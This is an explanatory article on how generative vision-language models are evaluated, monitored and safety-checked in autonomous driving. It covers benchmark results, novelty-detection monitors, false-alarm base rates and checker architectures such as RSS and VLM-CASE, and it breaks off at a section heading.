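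People had checked the descriptions for the validation scenes, which they could not do for a car in traffic. The test scenes used unchecked descriptions, so the planner can evidently work despite some mistakes, but the team did not repeat the comparison on those scenes. The VLM also finished running before the planner started, so the scores don't account for any delay it would cause.

All five planners use language models, so the comparison can't show whether language models are necessary. Xu and colleagues report that the top methods on Waymo's public leaderboard include diffusion models (which, like flow matching, turn noise into a trajectory) and conventional neural networks as well as multimodal language models.

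### Results in simulation and on the road

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in closed loop on 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The model left the drivable area in 11% of scenes (±2 percentage points), compared with 17% (±3) for a version trained only on trajectories. That is about eight scenes instead of 13, an encouraging but inconclusive difference.

In the abstract, NVIDIA also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users. The rate fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene out of 75, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the model's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

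Other parts of the design had larger effects. In a separate AlpaSim test, generating trajectories by flow matching instead of one token at a time increased the distance between at-fault incidents from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. Reinforcement learning also helped, mainly through a penalty for unsafe trajectories, which is unrelated to explanations. Rewarding only good reasoning and agreement reduced the rate of close encounters in planned trajectories from 6.9% to 6.2%. The rate fell to 3.7% when NVIDIA added the penalty.

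Making the model larger has brought only a small improvement since then. NVIDIA compared Alpamayo 2 Super with the much smaller Alpamayo 1.5. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the average error was 0.911 metres for the larger model and 0.916 metres for the smaller one. In closed loop, on 913 reconstructed scenes, the AlpaSim score rose from 1.37 (±0.10) to 1.50 (±0.13). That increase could be due to chance, and the larger model also has a different language backbone.

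SteerVLA has the strongest closed-loop result in rare situations. Gao and colleagues tested it on Bench2Drive, which has 220 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for infractions. SteerVLA scored 90.71, while SimLingo, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 85.94. On 11 long-tail scenarios they selected, such as construction sites and accidents blocking the lane, SteerVLA's lead grew from 4.77 points to 8.04.

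To find the source of the overall gain, Gao and colleagues trained the two-model design on SimLingo's original language labels, and it scored 88.81. Splitting the work between two models therefore accounts for 2.87 of the 4.77 points, and more detailed labels and reasoning account for the other 1.90. But SimLingo uses one model with about a billion parameters and SteerVLA uses two models, so some of the benefit may come from size. The score also doesn't reflect SteerVLA's 2.5-second delay.

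Gao and colleagues also compared SteerVLA's plans with recorded drives on real roads. There it did about as well as existing methods, not better.

The road evidence is thinner still. For its city test of Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA gives no mileage and no count of rare situations.

### Plausible answers without evidence

A vision-language model (VLM) can give a reasonable-sounding answer without using the image. To check for this, Xie, Kong and colleagues built a benchmark called DriveBench in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025). Models answer 20,498 questions about 19,200 images under 17 conditions, which include clean images, degraded images and one condition with no image.

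*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) summarises the main finding that VLMs often give plausible answers with no proper basis in what the camera shows. It also points out that "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of an earlier set of questions about what the car will do, so a model that always gave this answer would look fairly accurate without seeing any image. That model would be wrong whenever the car needed to turn, and a useful test would concentrate on those cases.

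Models also overlook things that are present. Before reinforcement learning, one version of Alpamayo-R1 described a construction zone as an ordinary drive behind a red car and did not mention the barriers. After reinforcement learning, it mentioned the barriers and planned to move around them. NVIDIA selected this example, so it shows that training can correct such an error but not how often it does. NVIDIA warns that a model trained only to imitate explanations may also cite causes that aren't in the scene.

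Fluent text can make these errors harder to notice. When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for its explanations, the average trajectory error rose from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. NVIDIA describes the risk as "ungrounded or overconfident reasoning". Wagner and colleagues also found nonsensical text accompanying sensible trajectories.

A model that can read may also give weight to words unrelated to driving, such as an advertisement on the back of a lorry or a slogan on a T-shirt. Conventional planners are less prone to this error because they usually receive only the text that engineers chose to extract, such as speed limits. KITScenes LongTail, nuReasoning and Waymo's dataset don't score this kind of error separately.

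### Do models only guess where data are thin?

Missy Cummings directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University and was a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that driving software and large language models share a basic weakness. Both use patterns in past data to predict what comes next, and neither can assess whether its prediction is good enough for the situation. They therefore perform poorly when the world doesn't match their training data.

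In one of her examples, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, drove into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had measured the position correctly, but the model rejected that data.

Cummings has since extended the argument to generative models. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and says its creativity and unpredictability have the same source. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, she calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and unsuitable wherever a mistake could kill people. That paper is about weapons, but the principle would also rule out using a generative model to control a car.

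In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that more complicated domains tend to contain more unanticipated cases, and that roads are very complicated.

Developers reply that fewer scenes will be truly new to a broadly trained model. NVIDIA argued at the launch of the Alpamayo models that models that reason about cause and effect are needed most in situations outside their training experience, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*. Rahul Jain states the underlying premise more cautiously in USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, saying that if the training data come from a wide variety of settings, the model "may then generalize well" to new ones.

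The KITScenes results give the developers some support. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 4.18 and 4.05 without special training for driving. Both beat the dedicated driving models UniAD and DMAD. If general-purpose models were only guessing in rare scenes, they should have done worse.

Huang and colleagues found limits to this general knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of their multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene, but when asked for an object's coordinates, it was close enough only 2.4% of the time. It correctly judged whether an alternative action would be safe in only 38% of cases. After training on nuReasoning, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 93%, 52% and 83% on the same three tests.

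Huang and colleagues trained their model on NAVSIM, a dataset of mostly ordinary driving, and then tested it on the difficult scenes in nuReasoning. It scored 52.63, compared with 64.98 when it trained on nuReasoning's own scenes, even without explanations. Both versions started from the same web-trained VLM, so web training did not make up for the missing examples of difficult driving. Differences in cameras and driving style between the two datasets may explain part of the gap.

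Alpamayo 1.5 also did poorly on nuReasoning when it had not trained on the dataset. It scored 50.45, while UniAD, an older and simpler model that had trained on nuReasoning, scored 55.65. On KITScenes, which neither model had trained on, Alpamayo 1.5 was well ahead. Training on relevant driving data can evidently help more than using a larger model with broader knowledge.

But Alpamayo lost most of its points because it drove less like the recorded drivers. It avoided collisions about as well as UniAD, scoring 90.3 against 88.9, even though it had not been trained on Motional's data.

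Each side is therefore right about a different part of driving. Broad training helps a model recognise what is happening and identify a sensible response. It helps much less with locating objects and planning the car's path, for which models still depend on examples of similar driving. A VLM's training might well have covered buses with a joint in the middle, but Cruise's car also needed to use the correct measurement of where the bus ended.

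Cummings's point about changing answers is easier to address. Developers can make a model return the same output for the same input, as NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super does by fixing the random seed. But the model can still be consistently wrong, and the car could still respond differently each time it passes the same roadworks, because no two drives produce identical images.

### Recorded scenes and missing fleet data

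These datasets contain only scenes that were recorded and recognised as unusual. Waymo's search relied on labels from its own perception and prediction software, so it would tend to miss scenes in which that software failed to detect the important object. Huang and colleagues used Gemini to rate the difficulty of each clip from the front camera, and human experts checked only clips rated at least 5 out of 10. If Gemini failed to identify a dangerous scene as unusual, the scene probably never entered the benchmark. This may inflate VLMs' scores in particular, because the benchmark leaves out the scenes that a VLM is most likely to misread.

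Most of the scenes also belong to familiar categories. Work zones make up a large share of nuReasoning, and Bench2Drive's rare scenarios include construction sites, accidents and jaywalking pedestrians. Under SOTIF, these are known hazards (Area 2). When Huang and colleagues limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. Part of the drop may reflect having fewer clips, but if a model needs that many examples of work zones, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a situation it has no examples of.

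Open-loop scores are also weak predictors of how well a system drives. Wagner and colleagues compared two of them with closed-loop driving scores in simulation. Distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.45, and the team's own score had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that the two scores account for about 20% and 35% of the variation in closed-loop performance.

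A planner's rank can depend on the measure. Of the five planners that Tang and colleagues compared on Waymo's test set, Dream-VLA had the second-best Rater Feedback Score but the largest distance error over three seconds. NVIDIA now considers open-loop evaluation insufficient for reasoning models.

Closed-loop simulation has its own gaps. In NVIDIA's test of Alpamayo-R1, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so they could not brake for it or make room. NVIDIA also excluded incidents that happened after the car had moved more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there. That is reasonable, but a car may need to move further than that from the route to respond to a surprise. NVIDIA has since released simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

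No operator has published fleet data that isolate the effect of a generative model. Waymo's crash record covers the whole system, including its lidar, conventional planning software and validation layer, and Waymo's releases change many things at once. The company could better measure the VLM's contribution, at least in situations the fleet has already encountered, by simulating those unusual situations with and without the VLM's output and comparing the collisions, illegal manoeuvres and needless stops.

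## Can the car tell that a situation is new to it?

A car can often detect that a scene looks unusual. But current methods raise false alarms too often for the car to stop at every warning, and they may give no warning when the car misinterprets a familiar-looking scene with high confidence.

Detecting new situations matters because something has to determine when the car should slow down, call a slower model or ask a person for help. *DRIFT* (2026) explains that many driving systems save computing time by running a VLM only when they need it. Even if the VLM would recognise a police traffic break, it can't help such a car unless something calls it. One possible trigger is an alarm from a novelty monitor, which is software that estimates whether the present scene is out-of-distribution.

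*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) instead proposes triggering the slow model based on how much it is likely to improve the plan. A car may be unable to tell whether a figure behind a fence is a person or a statue, but if it would drive the same way in either case, there is no reason to call the slow model.

### What the monitors measure

Most monitors compute a score for each scene and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some store the embeddings of scenes from earlier drives and measure how far the current scene is from the most similar ones. A large distance means the car has encountered nothing like the current scene, at least in the respects the embeddings capture, which may include lighting and road surface as well as the meaning of the scene.

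Another method compares several planners trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree in familiar scenes and disagree where they had little relevant training data. *Mimir* (2025) points out that training several models takes a lot of computation. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead draws many trajectories from a diffusion planner and measures their spread. A simple rule based on the spread improved the driving score in the CARLA simulator by 1.7%.

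*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) also lists reconstruction error among the standard methods. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and it tends to make larger errors on images unlike those it was trained on.

A monitor can apply the same idea over time by measuring prediction error. A world model forecasts how a scene will unfold, and the monitor compares the forecast with what happens next. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which concerns robots, divides the error by the uncertainty the model predicted, so an error of half a metre counts for much less if the model had predicted a wide range of outcomes.

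This method suits the police traffic break because the patrol car's weaving would repeatedly contradict a forecast that it will stay in its lane. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) includes a detector of this kind for individual road users, along with detectors for the scene's appearance and for the relative motion of two road users.

Finally, a developer can ask a VLM whether the scene is unusual. The answer reflects the VLM's general knowledge, which may differ from the planner's training data. A VLM would probably classify a snowy street as normal even if the planner had been trained only on data from San Francisco.

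### Where to set the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Engineers collect scores from n ordinary scenes that they did not use for training, and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at number k in the list:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If a new ordinary scene comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, engineers need at least 999 scenes, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them.

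The guarantee requires the new scene and the calibration scenes to be exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled without changing the statistics. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the method to limit false alarms in robots, states this condition. Thousands of consecutive video frames from one street would not meet it. Limiting false alarms also does not guarantee how many real surprises the monitor will detect.

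Engineers can calibrate on dangerous examples instead, to limit missed detections. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two VLMs camera images with a planned trajectory drawn on them. Without calibration, the VLMs flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the trajectories that led to a collision in the CARLA simulator. With calibration and a small classifier trained on the VLMs' internal states, they flagged 89.6% and 88.4%, close to the 90% target, but they also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe trajectories.

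The test scenarios were new, but they were of the same three types as the calibration scenarios: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. A guarantee against missed detections is weakest for unforeseen scenarios, because it depends on future dangers resembling those in the calibration set.

### Strange scenes and hazardous scenes

A monitor that measures only how strange an object is could raise false alarms and miss real hazards. It could flag a car painted to look like a cow, which is harmless because it still moves like a car. It could also miss a single traffic cone in the middle of a lane, which may mark an open manhole, because cones are among the most familiar objects on the road.

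In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should detect the model's errors, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. One of their image classifiers was correct on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of artificially brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every brightened image as novel and accepted every ordinary one would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also miss the classifier's errors on 6.3% of the ordinary images.

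*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that a model may fail to learn a traffic sign because of how engineers trained it, even if the sign is in the training data and within the operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate monitors for operating conditions, unfamiliar data and model errors. It reports a test of this approach on software that finds runways for landing aircraft.

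### A fast check and a slow one

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that checks separately whether a situation is unusual and whether it is dangerous. Many later designs build on AESOP.

Before deployment, a language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings, which the system stores. During operation, the system computes the embedding e of the current scene and compares it with each stored embedding e_i. The simplest version of the score is:

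s(e) = −max_i [(e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)]

The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A score of −1 is a perfect match with an earlier scene, and higher scores mean less similarity. In their main tests, Sinha and colleagues used the five most similar scenes instead of one. They set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes fell below it, so about one in 20 triggers an alarm.

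After an alarm, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallback manoeuvres. It can choose one of them or let the robot continue.

Meanwhile, the controller must keep the fallbacks available. It plans a separate trajectory to each safe stopping place, but makes them all identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the language model should need. The robot follows this shared part while it waits. Suppose a car could either stop in its lane or pull onto a shoulder 100 metres ahead. Until it had an answer, it could not pass the shoulder or go too fast to stop, so it would usually slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the chosen fallback remains possible if at least one is possible at the start, the controller's model of the robot's motion is accurate, and the answer arrives within K steps.

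They tested this in 500 simulated drone flights. With this method, the drone reached the chosen landing area every time, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that didn't account for the language model's delay and 15% for one that started planning a fallback only after detecting danger. This is strong evidence for preparing fallbacks early, but a car on a freeway can't wait in place the way a hovering drone can.

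For driving, the team tested only detection, using scenes in the CARLA simulator based on real failures, such as a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. The best text embeddings detected 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4V, reasoning step by step, detected 89% with a 10% false-alarm rate. But the embedding model received perfect lists of the objects present, which a car would not have.

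A version that used image embeddings directly detected 86%, also with 5% false alarms. When its stored scenes came only from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the new streets themselves looked unfamiliar. A fleet entering a new city could have the same problem.

GPT-4's step-by-step answers were also too slow for the drone simulation. They took an average of 18.9 seconds over a network, but the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 567 metres in 18.9 seconds.

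*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that doesn't need engineers to define stopping places by hand. A vision-language model looks for suitable places in advance, and a language model lists ways a place could be dangerous. With its best settings, the system recognised 83% of unsafe and 98% of safe situations in written vehicle scenarios. It still depends on a separate monitor to raise the alarm.

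### Later monitors on driving scenes

Training a small model to detect anomalies has worked better than prompting a large one. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, tested 33 vision-language models (VLMs) on real driving images. Prompted to classify scenes as anomalous or not, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 70% of the anomalies and took 24.9 seconds per image. The team then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters, which detected 90.8% and took 0.08 seconds per image. This model works on single images, so it could not detect a patrol car's weaving.

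More specific prompts can also help. *Vision and Language* (2026) found fewer false alarms with prompts that named categories of hazard than with one broad "hazard" prompt. But someone has to think of the categories beforehand, which is hard to do for unforeseen scenarios.

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model that answers in about half a second. On clips for the British driving theory test, the model detected 77.3% of hazards but raised false alarms in 46.7% of normal segments. One way of compressing the model, which had worked well on still images, reduced detection in video to 10.6%. Developers therefore need to retest a monitor after any change, even one meant only to make it faster.

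Much of the same team later tested a monitor that compares the car's action with what the scene requires (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*). Wrong actions include braking for a stop sign printed on a billboard and driving over a fire hose in use. In generated videos, the monitor detected 77.3% of wrong actions and raised false alarms for 12% of correct ones. In a variant of the test, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Its median response time was 47 seconds, so for now it is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to monitoring a car as it drives.

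### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because real surprises are so rare. Suppose it checks the scene once a second, a real surprise occurs once every 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), and the monitor detects 99% of surprises with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 checks, it would raise:

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 true alarms
- 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alarms

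Only about 1% of alarms would be real. The monitors tested so far have much higher false-alarm rates than 0.1%.

| Monitor | Detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 99% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, fine-tuned model | 91% | about 3% | about 3,000 |
| Sinha and colleagues, text embeddings | 95% | 5% | 5,000 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 12,000 |
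| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77% | 47% | 47,000 |

The tests define anomalies differently, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. Some tests also use unusually difficult scenes, so there might be fewer false alarms on a quiet road. Still, the lowest false-alarm rate in these tests is about 30 times the rate in the example.

Rarity also makes test results look better than they are. Runwal and colleagues report that 82.8% of their monitor's alarms on images of road damage were correct. But 79% of the images showed damage, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every image would have been correct almost as often.

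In the worked example, a car would have a false alarm about every 17 minutes. If it braked hard each time, it would annoy passengers and risk being hit from behind. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove for ten hours a day and called staff at every alarm, the staff would receive about 160,000 needless calls a day.

One remedy is to act only when an alarm persists, as Runwal and colleagues recommend. Errors in successive checks are rarely independent, since a billboard that triggers a false alarm now will probably trigger another a second later. If half of all false alarms last into the next check, requiring two alarms in a row removes only the other half. If errors were independent, the rule would cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, while still detecting 98% of surprises that last long enough. It also adds a second of delay, which is acceptable for a closed ramp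 but not for a car cutting in.

Graded responses are more promising because they make false alarms less disruptive. At the first alarm, the car could reduce its speed slightly and call the slow model, contacting staff only if that model finds a possible hazard. Slowing from 30 to 27 metres per second for five seconds delays the trip by about half a second, so 100 false alarms over 28 hours of driving would add less than a minute.

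The slow model can also filter the alarms. In written air-taxi scenarios, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised 89% of hazardous anomalies and wrongly intervened in 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, the filter would cut the 100 false alarms to 10, or about 11 for each real surprise it kept. It would also discard some real surprises that the monitor had detected.

### When there is no alarm

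A novelty monitor may not raise an alarm when the car confidently misreads a situation. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, for example, so a monitor would probably not have reacted when Waymo's cars drove past one.

Checking for disagreement between planners can also miss such errors, because planners that all learned the same mistake from the same data will agree on the wrong trajectory. A VLM's own confidence is not a reliable substitute, since *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that more accurate answers do not always come with more reliable confidence.

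Lowering the threshold would catch some of these cases, but only those with slightly raised scores, and it would add many more false alarms. A better approach is to check the model's conclusion against information it did not use or gave too little weight. A separate comparison of the Cruise robotaxi's planned path with the lidar data could have detected the conflict before the car hit the articulated bus, even if nothing about the bus looked new.

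## Can a safety checker contain a wrong answer?

A simple safety checker compares a planned path with lidar data before the car follows it. Safety checkers can stop many plans that would lead straight to a collision, even if nobody has verified the model that proposed them. They offer much less protection when a plan is wrong for another reason, such as taking the car down an empty lane that road workers have closed. The response a checker substitutes for a rejected plan, usually a stop, can also be dangerous.

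### Letting a simple component overrule a complex one

Nobody can prove that a model with ten billion parameters will never propose a dangerous trajectory, but engineers may be able to prove some properties of a much smaller program that checks the trajectory afterwards. In the doer/checker pattern, an unverified "doer" proposes an action, and a simpler, verified checker approves or rejects it. The safety argument depends on the checker, so the doer can be as complex as its developers like.

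*Patronus* (Pal, 2026) summarises the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, as a simple, verified controller that supervises a complex one and takes over when needed. This backup has to take over while it can still recover. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The backup needs 40 metres to stop. The complex controller can keep control at 60 metres, but it must hand over before the distance falls to 40, even if it has a good plan for steering around the lorry.

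This arrangement suits a generative model that is usually right but occasionally badly wrong. It works only if the checker tests for the right dangers, uses accurate information, and has a safe alternative to the plan it rejects.

### A safe following distance

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules in 2017 that a checker can calculate from speeds and distances. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is:

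d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the braking rate that the rear car will at least achieve once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

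The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the rear car will not hit the front car even in this bad case, so the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Before the rear car responds, it covers 10 + 0.25, or 10.25 metres, and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs 441/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop, while the front car stops in 400/16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

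The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. If the car takes 2.5 seconds to respond because it has to wait for a slow language model, the gap rises to 109 metres. The checker and the brakes therefore have to work without waiting for the model.

According to *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), RSS guarantees that a car making the proper response never causes a collision, but the car can still be in one. If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap is already too small, and the checker can only command braking. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or the rear car's tyres cannot deliver b_min.

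Reachability analysis covers more kinds of movement. It calculates every position a road user could reach within a given time. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres per second could be up to 3 metres away after one second and 9 metres away after three. The checker rejects a trajectory if it would put the car anywhere the pedestrian could be at that moment. Over several seconds these regions can cover the whole road, so a practical checker may require only that the car can always stop before it enters one.

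A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the actual gap minus the RSS gap. The controller must then satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

With k = 0.5 per second, a car with 10 metres to spare is allowed to lose that margin at up to 5 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, the limit is 1 metre per second. Software changes the requested steering or braking only as much as needed to meet the condition.

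### A checker that is itself AI

Waymo's vehicles have an on-board validation layer that is separate from the driving models. It checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers this separation non-negotiable for driverless operation at scale.

Waymo's checking layer is also AI-based, and the company says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This makes sense because a formula can check following distance, but checking compliance with traffic law may require recognizing a police officer in the road and interpreting a hand signal. But each learned part makes the layer harder to verify, which weakens the original argument for having a checker. Waymo has not said which checks use learned models. If fixed equations alone enforce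 the physical limits, engineers could still verify that part conventionally.

A learned checker may also make the same mistakes as the doer. Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once every 10 million miles. But if both misread the scene in the same way for 10% of the dangerous plans, one gets through about every 100,000 miles. Different sensors and training data would reduce these shared errors, but Waymo has not described how much it separates the two.

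In the autumn of 2026, after Waymo had described a layer that checks trajectories against traffic laws, its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The layer either did not identify the closures or did not prevent the cars from entering. Waymo has not published how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often those rejections are correct.

### Letting a VLM set the limits

Yang and colleagues point out that fixed limits suited to dry asphalt are unsafe on ice, but making them cautious enough for ice would severely restrict driving on dry asphalt. Their system, VLM-CASE, lets a VLM adjust the limits to the conditions and leaves all the driving to a conventional controller.

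Every two seconds, the VLM labels an image from the front camera. It chooses dry, wet or snow for the road surface, and makes similar choices for weather, time of day and street lighting. A table converts the labels into a friction coefficient μ and a visibility score. Friction limits the car's total acceleration:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here a_x is acceleration or braking, a_y is sideways acceleration in a curve, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes hard therefore has less grip left for steering. On snow, with μ = 0.2, the car can brake at no more than 1.96 metres per second squared. Using that value for b_min in the RSS example raises the safe gap from 40 to 98 metres. Poor visibility adds a further margin that grows with speed. The controller sets steering and braking within these limits 20 times a second, without waiting for the VLM.

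Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator with a car ahead that braked hard to a stop. The table shows how many of 18 runs each controller completed safely in each condition.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| VLM adjusts driving preferences, not limits | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Envelope fixed for good conditions | 18 | 17 | 9 |
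| VLM-CASE | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The comparison with the fixed envelope is the most informative, because only the adjustment differs. The controller in the second row originally had no steering, so the team added a basic steering method, and the failures were mostly on curves. VLM-CASE completed all 54 runs, but at 95% confidence this result is consistent with a failure rate of about 5%. The runs covered 18 scenarios three times each, so they provide less evidence than 54 different scenarios would.

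The formal limits depend on the VLM's labels being correct. Fine-tuning raised the share of test images in which the VLM got all four labels right from 42.5% to 98.3%. It labelled the road surface correctly 99.4% of the time. If the remaining errors were equally common on the road, a car would get about ten wrong surface labels an hour. Most might last two seconds and do no harm. But if the VLM kept reporting a dry road in clear weather while the car was on snow, the car could do as badly as it did with the fixed envelope, which failed in half of its runs on snow.

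However, the design's loosest limits are those for dry asphalt in clear daylight, so a wrong label cannot make the limits looser than those of a checker built for good weather. An operator loses this protection if it starts sending cars into snow because it expects the VLM to tighten the limits enough.

Unforeseen conditions are harder because the VLM has to choose from the labels it has, and none of them describes black ice, spilled oil or deep water. It would probably label a flooded road as wet, and the envelope would let the car drive into the flood with a longer following distance. Yang and colleagues suggest using richer scene descriptions to handle conditions that the current labels don't cover.

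### Letting a VLA choose from a checked menu

Patronus restricts the model's choices instead of using the model to set limits. Twenty times a second, a conventional planner lists up to six options: staying in the lane, moving slightly left or right, changing lanes in either direction, or making an emergency stop. It removes any option that passes too close to an obstacle. The model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, then chooses from the remaining options, and the planner uses a default if it gets no usable answer.

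The model can also output an action outside the listed options, but a veto blocks it unless conventional software finds a physical reason for it. Emergency acceleration requires a vehicle within 30 metres behind, closing at more than 5 metres per second. A separate emergency brake can override every other component.

Pal does not offer a proof of safety. The check compares each path with the current positions of other road users but does not project their movement, so an approved path can cross that of a moving car. The check also relies on perfect perception, because the software reads positions directly from the CARLA simulator, including those of pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks.

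Pal published an audit of 36 simulated episodes, about 33 minutes of driving, rather than benchmark scores. Four episodes included a collision, but Pal did not report who was at fault. The car followed the default lane-keeping option on 91% of time steps. It spent 23% of time steps waiting for the model to suggest a way out of a deadlock, and it received a usable plan in only three of eight deadlocks. The model took a median of 10.9 seconds to answer.

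The veto never triggered. Other code had converted the model's braking and swerving requests into menu options before they reached the veto, and the model never asked for emergency acceleration. An engineer who looked only at the veto log might have concluded that the model was behaving well, even though the veto had not checked anything. Developers can test for this by inserting dangerous trajectories and confirming that the checker rejects them.

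### Wrong plans that pass the check

Suppose road workers have closed a freeway lane with cones, and the next 300 metres of it are empty. A car plans to drive between two cones and continue along the lane. RSS finds no vehicle ahead, reachability analysis finds nobody who could enter the car's path in the next few seconds, and the tyres have plenty of grip. A checker that tests only for collisions would approve the plan. It would also let the car speed up, as Elliot Slade's robotaxi did after it "went through the cones", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

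The danger comes from what the cones indicate, which may be workers or a trench beyond the next bend. The police traffic break is similar, because officers are deliberately keeping the road beyond the patrol car empty. Passing a stopped school bus at 5 mph is also dangerous because of what the stopped bus means, even if no child has stepped out yet.

Engineers could add a rule against entering closed lanes, but the checker would then have to recognise the closure, which the driving model may have failed to do. A cruder rule that treats any row of cones as a solid wall might work better, because the checker would have to detect the cones but not interpret them. This rule would have stopped a car that detected the cones and drove between them, but it would also trap a car where the crew had left a gap for traffic.

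### When the measurements are wrong

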